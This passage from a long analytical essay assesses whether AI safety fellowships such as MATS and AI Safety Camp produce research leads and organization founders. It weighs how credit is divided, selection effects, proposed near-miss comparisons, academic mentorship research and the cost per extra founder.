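Respondents to the Arb survey also named Apollo among the projects they had pursued with people from the camp. This weakens Hobbhahn's reason for crediting MATS if the founders already knew and trusted one another from the camp, since they would then have needed MATS less. But Apollo may have needed both programs if each introduced different members of the team.

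### Dividing the credit

Suppose Apollo would not exist if either program had been missing. Without MATS, there would be one fewer organization, so MATS's counterfactual contribution is one. By the same reasoning, the camp's contribution is also one. Each calculation is correct, but adding them would credit the programs with two organizations when there is only one.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a result among contributors so that the shares add up to the total. Each contributor's share is the average of what it adds on arrival, taken over every order in which the contributors could arrive one at a time. If MATS arrives first, it adds nothing, and the camp then adds one organization because both programs are present. If the camp arrives first, it adds nothing and MATS adds the organization. Each program's share is (0 + 1)/2, or one half.

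The two measures answer different questions, as the following cases show.

| What Apollo needed | Contribution of MATS, counterfactual | Contribution of the camp, counterfactual | Shapley value of MATS | Shapley value of the camp |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both programs | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Either program | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| MATS only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The Shapley value gives each program half the credit for Apollo whether both programs were needed or either would have been enough. A funder who knew only the Shapley values therefore could not tell whether closing one program would have prevented Apollo's founding or made no difference.

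Real cases fall in between. Suppose Apollo had a 10% chance of forming with neither program, 50% with MATS alone, 30% with the camp alone and 90% with both. Removing MATS would lower the chance by 60 percentage points, and removing the camp would lower it by 40. These add up to 100, but the two programs together raised the chance by only 80. The Shapley values are 50 points for MATS and 30 for the camp, which add up to 80.

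Funders and founders also contribute. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for Hobbhahn's early safety research and for the project that came out of Bushnaq's camp. If its money was also necessary, three contributors each have a counterfactual contribution of one, and the Shapley value of each falls to a third. Adding Hobbhahn, who was surely necessary, reduces it to a quarter. The Shapley value of MATS therefore depends partly on which contributors are counted, while its counterfactual contribution stays at one.

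### Which figure a funder should use

A funder deciding whether to support one program when the other will run regardless should judge it by its counterfactual contribution. AI Safety Camp once asked donors for $58,000 to run a minimal version of its tenth edition. A donor could assume that MATS would continue, so the useful question was how much the camp would add to what MATS already contributed.

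A funder deciding about both programs together should estimate what the pair would produce and count each organization once. Two funders who decide separately can overspend if neither treats the other's decision as settled. Suppose each program costs $2 million, both are necessary, and the only result is one organization that the funders value at $3 million. Each funder may reason that it is getting a $3 million organization for $2 million, but together they would spend $4 million. The Shapley value of each program is $1.5 million, less than its cost, so funders who used it would decline to fund either program.

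But if one program has already spent its $2 million, the other funder can still get an organization worth $3 million by spending $2 million more. Relying on the Shapley value would wrongly lead that funder to decline. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing a shared bill between funders, or to comparing the past results of several programs without counting any result twice.

Neither figure for Apollo directly measures what another cohort would contribute. Newcomers in 2026 can choose among more programs than Hobbhahn could in 2022, so a founder whom MATS turned away would have more chances to meet colleagues elsewhere. MATS could therefore make less difference than it did, even if the program is just as good. A funder paying for extra places also needs to know what the extra fellows would achieve, which could be much less than the average if a few people account for most of the results.

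Larger cohorts also take up more of mentors' time. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 mentors about taking on one more fellow, 95% said they would take the time from their own projects. A funder should subtract that lost research from the extra fellow's likely contribution.

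## Whether alumni founders show that these programs produce research leads

To get from organizations such as Apollo and Timaeus to the claim that mentor-led fellowships are a good source of research leads, an argument needs four premises:

- Alumni found organizations at a notable rate.
- The founders direct research of their own.
- The fellowship helped make them able to do so.
- Other uses of the same people and money would have produced fewer research leads.

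The public record of what alumni have done is enough to roughly judge the founding rate and the founders' research. Claims about how much the fellowship helped, and about other uses of the money, depend on what would have happened otherwise, and a list of founders provides very little evidence about that.

### The founding rate and the founders' research

MATS's figure of 10% has no published benchmark, such as the share of similar researchers who found safety organizations without a fellowship. The size of the field allows a rough comparison. Kidd counted roughly 150 organizations promoting AI safety in November 2025, and the 14 that MATS had named would make up about one in eleven of them, which is a lot for a program then four years old. In its call for the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS also counted more than 30 "initiatives" founded by alumni, but that word could cover a conference or a training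 course, so the higher number adds little evidence.

Several founders clearly direct research. Hobbhahn and Riechers lead research organizations, and Hoogland led one until it merged into Resolution. But at least three of the 17 organizations identified so far do no research, so the founding rate overstates the supply of research leads. It also leaves out alumni such as Joseph Bloom, who leads a team inside a government institute.

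Some critics accept that alumni direct research but doubt that the research is useful. Counting founders cannot resolve this disagreement about which research matters. A commenter named Jeremy argued under Kidd's 2025 essay, *AI safety undervalues founders*, that people drawn into the field tend to slip from the real problem to an easier one, and that founders are especially prone to this. Jeremy thought MATS had made the same mistake by dropping mentors who worked on the hard problems. Kidd replied that this involved two mentors and that MATS had made the decision with advice from its selection committee and past fellows.

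### Founders who would have founded anyway

People who get into MATS are probably more likely than most to start an organization, with or without the program's help. They sought out an unusual program, and its staff and mentors chose them from many applicants. Selection alone could therefore explain a high founding rate among alumni.

Suppose MATS admits 300 people and 30 of them (10%) go on to found safety organizations. If 24 (8%) would have done so without the program, it accounts for six founders. If 1% of rejected applicants also become founders, comparing them with fellows would suggest that the program raises the rate by nine percentage points, when it actually raises it by two.

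MATS could even reduce the number of founders, because a fellowship makes people easier to hire, and a job at an AI company is an alternative to founding an organization. If 12% of the 300 alumni would have founded something without MATS, the observed 10% would mean that the program led to six fewer founders.

Kidd claims little credit for MATS's founders, though he has every reason to claim more. In a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, he wrote that about all he had done to encourage them was to give a short talk in each program and invite interested fellows to chat with him. He thinks founders "self-select" once someone makes the option clear, and he expects that most of MATS's founders were already interested. Interest alone doesn't produce an organization, so his comment doesn't show what the founding rate would have been without MATS, but it does suggest that the program did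 little to create the ambition to found one.

The individual cases differ. Riechers was working on Simplex's central idea before he became a fellow, which fits Kidd's description. Hobbhahn's account of Apollo suggests the opposite, since he says he and his colleagues came to trust one another during the fellowship. In a testimonial on the MATS home page, Kay Kozaronek credits the program with "a newfound entrepreneurial spirit" and with teaching fundraising. Kozaronek now works on AI Safety Connect, a new organization that brings diplomats together with people in AI safety. The program may well have changed Kozaronek's ambitions, but not toward leading research.

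### A comparison with near misses

Researchers could remove most of the selection problem by comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed out. Using rankings that MATS already has, they could spend several years following the last applicant to whom each mentor offered a place and the next applicant on that mentor's list. Because the two ranked so closely, they should be about equally likely to become founders without the program. If more of the applicants with offers became founders, the offer would be the most likely reason.

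Some applicants who narrowly miss a place get into MATS a year later or join another fellowship, such as Astra. The researchers would have to keep these people in the near-miss group, because removing the most persistent applicants would bring back the selection problem. The study would then measure what an offer from MATS adds to an applicant's other options, which is what a funder needs to know.

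A bigger difficulty is that founders are rare. The number of people required depends on how large the effect is. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the numbers are roughly:

| Founding rate with an offer | Founding rate without one | People needed in each group |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 2% | 140 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |

If each of the 57 mentors in the summer 2025 cohort supplied one pair, three cohorts of that size would be enough to detect the large effect. Detecting the small effect would take more than 50 cohorts. Researchers could get an answer sooner by measuring a more common outcome, such as leading a paper without the mentor or supervising someone else's research. Both are also closer to a research lead's work than registering a company is.

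Comparing fellows with near misses measures a program's effect only on applicants close to the cutoff. Someone with Riechers's record was probably well above it. If a few top fellows account for most of a program's impact, its effect on the last person admitted could be a poor guide to its effect on those few.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for MATS or any similar program. Kidd has suggested a looser one. SPAR, a remote program that allows part-time work and pays no stipend, accepted about 300 people in one 2025 round, roughly three times as many as MATS. Kidd would bet that SPAR participants' average research impact is lower, but he acknowledges there may be plenty of confounders and wrote that a long-term study of several programs "might be worth doing". Such a study would show whose alumni do best, but not which program helped its alumni most unless it also accounted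 for selection.

### Early cohorts and later ones

A program that produced founders in 2023 may no longer be producing them. At least rough fellowship dates are known for seven founders. Four of them, including Hobbhahn and Hoogland, were in the winter 2022–23 cohort, and Rumbelow was a fellow by early 2023. Feuillade-Montixi probably was too, because according to his profile on the MATS home page, he evaluated GPT-4 for METR after the program and before the model's release in March 2023. Only Riechers was a fellow later. The first four cohorts therefore probably supplied six of the seven, though they contain only about a quarter of the 631 participants so far.

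We should expect some imbalance, because earlier alumni have had longer to found something and MATS tends to profile people whose organizations are already known. It would be fairer to count only organizations that alumni founded within a year of finishing. Apollo, Timaeus and Leap Labs all started in 2023. If Rumbelow was in the winter 2022–23 cohort, as seems likely, at least three of its 58 fellows founded an organization that quickly. The same rate would give about five founders from the 98 fellows of summer 2025. MATS does not name the cohorts of most of its later founders, so outsiders can't check whether the rate has held.

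MATS has become much harder to get into. Kidd reported in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* that it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first program with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. He also said that the bar had risen with every program for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, was astonished by this claim and thought it "very very obvious" that the median participant had been getting worse for several cohorts. He wrote that by the end of a recent program, half of the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival.

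Kidd disputed that last claim from his own experience and cited better mentor ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a standardized coding test. Habryka correctly replied that a falling acceptance rate was no evidence against him, because he worried that MATS now attracts many people who want the credential. A cohort of 98 at a 4.3% acceptance rate implies about 2,300 applicants. If one in 20 applicants had a research direction of their own and selection ignored this, only about five of the 98 fellows would have one. In 2022 MATS accepted a third of a much smaller pool, and if half of that pool had a direction of their own, about half of the cohort would too.

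Another commenter suggested that the pool might have changed this way because people who had cared about AI safety for years applied to the first few programs, leaving fewer of them for later cohorts. If so, the early founders came partly from a backlog that MATS can't draw on again.

Despite their disagreement, Kidd and Habryka could both agree that recent fellows are better at running experiments and that a smaller proportion are likely to start an agenda. Habryka guessed that mentor ratings had risen because more mentors now look mainly for machine-learning skill. Kidd called this "basically correct" and considered it an advantage. He said MATS had improved mainly at training Iterators, and that the share of strong Connectors, who start new lines of work, seemed to have fallen, though he thought their number had generally risen because the program had grown.

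One alumnus, who was a fellow in both summer 2023 and summer 2025, guessed that quality had gone down slightly. He or she remembered more very impressive people in the earlier cohort, but also more "very incompetent" ones. The wider spread matters because founders come from the top of the range. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and only people who score above 3 on some scale found a good organization. In a cohort with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, about 2.3% would qualify. In a cohort with a higher average of 0.3 but a standard deviation of 1, only about 0.35% would. Better tests and stricter selection could therefore raise the average ability of fellows and still reduce the number of founders.

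Fellows also get fewer chances to practice choosing a problem. A MATS mentor who walked around a recent poster session thought most of the projects were fairly "shallow" investigations, but acknowledged that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months. Fellows' careers benefit most from results that others can easily judge, even when the mentor would rather they spent the time thinking. This mentor had begun selecting fellows who would be happy to think for the whole program without producing much. That could suit future research leads, but their record at the end of the program will look thin.

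### Whether people can learn to lead research by founding

A fellowship that lasts a few months can't give anyone much experience directing other people. Most founders must get that experience elsewhere if they need it before they start an organization, but if they can learn on the job, the fellowship only has to get them started.

Hobbhahn argued in 2023, soon after starting Apollo, that research leadership is hard but learnable. He knew many people who had never led research but who he thought could run an agenda for three to ten others. He expected them to make mistakes at first and improve with practice. They did not need a great agenda of their own, he argued, because they could spend the first year replicating or extending other people's work. He recommended trying it with two to five people for half a year, and thought MATS was a good place to do so. He gave Hoogland as one example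 of a promising junior researcher, and said he would have given more than $500,000 to fund a year of Hoogland's work if he had had the money. Hobbhahn acknowledged that he was biased because he had just started an organization.

Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy who focused mainly on grants for technical safety research, answered that seed funding for new organizations often led to complications, especially when the founders were young and inexperienced. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's training.

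Neel Nanda took a position close to Cotra's in the 2025 discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*. He recommended founding an organization only after gaining some experience in the field, because founders constantly have to judge what is best without a mentor to defer to, and often get no clear sign when they are wrong. He thought this applied even to people working within an established agenda, and that most attempts to found interpretability organizations were doomed. He struggled to think of a successful organization without at least one highly experienced and competent co-founder.

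Someone asked whether Apollo had had one. Another commenter suggested Chris Akin, its chief operating officer, but a third pointed out that Nanda had meant experience in AI safety, which Akin did not seem to have. Apollo is a partial counterexample, because Hobbhahn and Sharkey had some research experience but weren't veterans of the field. Timaeus and Simplex also began with experienced researchers from other fields, Murfet and Riechers respectively.

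Kidd responded to Nanda by citing Nanda's own career. When Kidd first approached him about mentoring at MATS, Nanda had relatively few papers and little experience supervising anyone, and he has since become one of the field's most influential mentors. This shows that inexperienced people can grow into leadership, but Kidd chose the example knowing how it had turned out. When others pressed him, Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research organizations, and he limited his argument for learning on the job to work such as advocacy, training programs and products. He and Nanda therefore hardly disagree about research organizations.

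If they are right, a fellowship is more likely to turn an experienced researcher toward AI safety than to turn a newcomer into a research lead within a year. Riechers best fits this pattern. It would also explain why the number of founders might not grow as fast as the number of skilled but junior fellows, at least for some years.

### What other sciences show about leaving a mentor's topic

The best evidence on whether mentors make a difference comes from academic science. In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) studied 37,157 mentors and students who published nearly 1.2 million papers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. They faced the same selection problem as anyone studying MATS, because the best students go to the best mentors.

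Ma and colleagues found groups of mentors who were similar on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and the rank of their university. In each group, one mentor later won a scientific prize. Ma and colleagues assumed that this mentor already had a skill that the others lacked and that applicants could not see it. They compared the future prizewinners' students who graduated before the prize with the other mentors' students. The two sets of students got first jobs at universities of similar rank, which supports the assumption that they were equally promising.

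The future prizewinners' students were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes. After adjusting for other differences, such as the student's citations and the mentor's number of students, the researchers still estimated their odds to be 2.1 times as high. The odds of election to the National Academy of Sciences were 1.4 times as high. This is fairly good evidence that students gain something from a mentor beyond what selection explains, but it isn't proof, because applicants may have known things about the mentors that the 11 measures missed.

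Students did better when their topics differed from their mentor's and when they wrote a smaller share of their papers with the mentor. The size of the coauthorship effect is uncertain because the figures in Ma and colleagues' text and regression table differ. In the text, the difference between students who wrote none of their papers with the mentor and those who wrote all of them is 1.5 in log odds, which would make the first group's odds of a prize about 4.5 times as high. The coefficients in the table are around 3, which would make them about 16 to 22 times as high. In Kellogg Insight's *What’s the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020), Uzzi said that students who apply a great mentor's skills to the mentor's own subject still do well, but those who apply them to a new subject do better. He and his colleagues think that mentors pass on tacit knowledge, such as how to choose a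 problem, which people learn mostly by working alongside someone.

If this is right, Hoogland may still have learned from Hubinger even though he moved away from Hubinger's line of work. But the researchers matched only the mentors, not the students who left with those who stayed, so the results do not show that leaving a mentor's subject makes people successful. More able students may be more willing to leave. Coauthorship is even harder to interpret, because scientists with long, successful careers write many papers after they stop working with their mentors. These were also doctoral students, who worked with their mentors for years rather than months.

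In the study by Ma and colleagues, the future prizewinners' students had weaker records than the comparison group for about ten years after graduating, averaging 28 citations a year against 37, and moved ahead only later. MATS is five years old, and five years after their students graduated, the better mentors in this study would have looked worse. Ma and colleagues also cite earlier research in which 62 highly productive mentors overwhelmingly named as their most successful students those whose careers were essentially identical to their own. Kidd uses mentor ratings as evidence that fellows have improved, but these ratings could have the same bias against fellows who are about to pursue work different from their mentors'.

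Later training could also have a large effect. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, analyzed 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that postdoctoral mentors contributed more to the researchers' success than graduate mentors did. A fellowship is shorter than either kind of training, but if the pattern carries over, the people a fellow works with afterward, such as Murfet in Hoogland's case, may matter more than the fellowship mentor.

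Other things being equal, mentors with more students had less successful students. In summer 2025 MATS had fewer than two fellows per mentor, so crowding was not yet a serious problem. According to the notes for BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, a podcast interview with Kidd, MATS has grown from 15 participants to 175 and plans to grow tenfold again. To keep the same ratio of fellows to mentors, it would need ten times as many mentors.

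### Other uses of the same people and money

In 2023 Hobbhahn thought that little would be lost if more than half of new safety organizations failed. He roughly guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them, so many founders and their employees would have contributed nothing without these organizations. A commenter asked whether someone able to found an organization might do more good as a manager in an existing one. Hobbhahn replied that it depended on how fast existing organizations were hiring and whether they would accept the person's agenda. He wrote that under normal circumstances, joining an organization and growing it from within would be better.

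MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*, the page for its 2026 founders' track, says that important organizations are increasingly short of managers and that money is arriving faster than the field can spend it. Someone who could run a research organization now has better alternatives to founding one than in 2023, so the field gives up more when that person founds one.

The cost of each extra founder depends heavily on how many alumni would have founded an organization anyway. At summer 2026 rates, stipends and compute budgets for 300 fellows total $8.1 million, excluding housing, staff and mentors' time.

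| Founding rate without the fellowship | Extra founders, if 10% of 300 are observed | Stipend and compute per extra founder |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 30 | $270,000 |
| 5% | 15 | $540,000 |
| 8% | 6 | $1,350,000 |

It would be unfair to attribute the whole cost to the founders, because the other fellows also do useful research and many are later hired to do more. But a funder who specifically wants research leads could compare the last row with what $1.35 million would buy elsewhere, such as several years of salary for an experienced researcher who wants to change fields.

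Training programs can also do harm. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders*, who helped MIRI with recruiting workshops between 2018 and 2020, had their clearest effect on a participant who had seemed uninterested in AI safety. That participant decided to work on it, and a few months later took a job making OpenAI's models more capable. Kidd estimated that about 2% of MATS alumni do that kind of work at the leading AI companies. Another 22% or so do safety work at for-profit companies, and readers who think such work mostly helps the companies' reputations will consider the harm greater.

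### Programs meant to produce founders

Some programs aim to produce new research agendas or organizations. Kidd calls Refine and a residency run by PIBBSS and Iliad "agenda incubators" and argues for more of them, but the essay gives no results for either, so it offers no founding rate to compare with that of MATS.

Catalyze Impact ran its first incubation program in London in the winter of 2024–25 and introduced eleven organizations at the end. They included Anchor Research, which tests how AI agents behave when they run for days or weeks, and TamperSec, which is developing a secure box that detects physical tampering with AI chips. Several had already received some funding. Later in 2025, Kidd listed TamperSec among venture-backed AI security start-ups.

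Catalyze Impact chose people because they wanted to found something, so its eleven organizations from one small program can't be fairly compared with one founder in ten fellows. TamperSec's founder had already been working on it full-time since September 2024, before the winter program. At least seven of the eleven organizations had only one founder, so Catalyze Impact often did not provide trusted colleagues, which Hobbhahn considered MATS's main contribution to Apollo.

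The two programs also overlap. Both Luthien, one of the eleven, and Catalyze Impact itself are on MATS's list of organizations founded by its alumni. Luthien's founder, Jai Dhyani, had worked as a machine-learning engineer for more than a decade, and Luthien set out to turn Redwood Research's work on AI control into tools that companies could use. An incubator can therefore produce a new organization without producing a new research agenda. *AI Safety Incubation Program Applications Open*, a call for applicants to an incubator, lists completing MATS as one way technical founders can qualify. Its organizers evidently see a fellowship as preparation for founding an organization rather than as an alternative to an incubator.

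One commenter on Kidd's essay doubted that incubators could find the most valuable projects. The commenter argued that a new organization is worth starting when everyone else has overlooked a problem, and that pitching ideas to funders and advisers mostly reproduces what they already believe. Kidd disagreed, saying that in his experience criticism of a plan helps reveal gaps, and that he would welcome a second Apollo even if it did much the same work. Simplex and Timaeus partly support the commenter's view, since each began with a theory that few people in AI safety were using. Apollo supports Kidd's view, because Hubinger had already published most of the case for it.

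MATS's track for founders is aimed less at research leads than its name might suggest. It seeks "general managers" to take on existing ideas, along with people who run training programs and events. One stream asks for substantial experience outside AI safety, such as five years at a leading consultancy, or a record of running a fellowship or talent program. Another, with Halcyon's investors and grantmakers, gives full freedom to people building products and organizations, while Halcyon's generalists would mainly match thousands of people in its database with jobs in its network. In a third stream, fellows spend a week or two deciding what to build and the rest of the program building it. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists a mentor from Resolution, so an organization that an alumnus helped found will help train other founders.

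The first cohort of this track finished on December 4, 2026, too recently to have a record. The Incubation track of the new Residency is closer to a program for research leads. MATS requires at least one member of each founding team to have safety-relevant research experience or other evidence of research ability, which is much as Nanda would advise. The Residency will accept up to 30 residents a year across its three tracks, and the first will start in early 2027.
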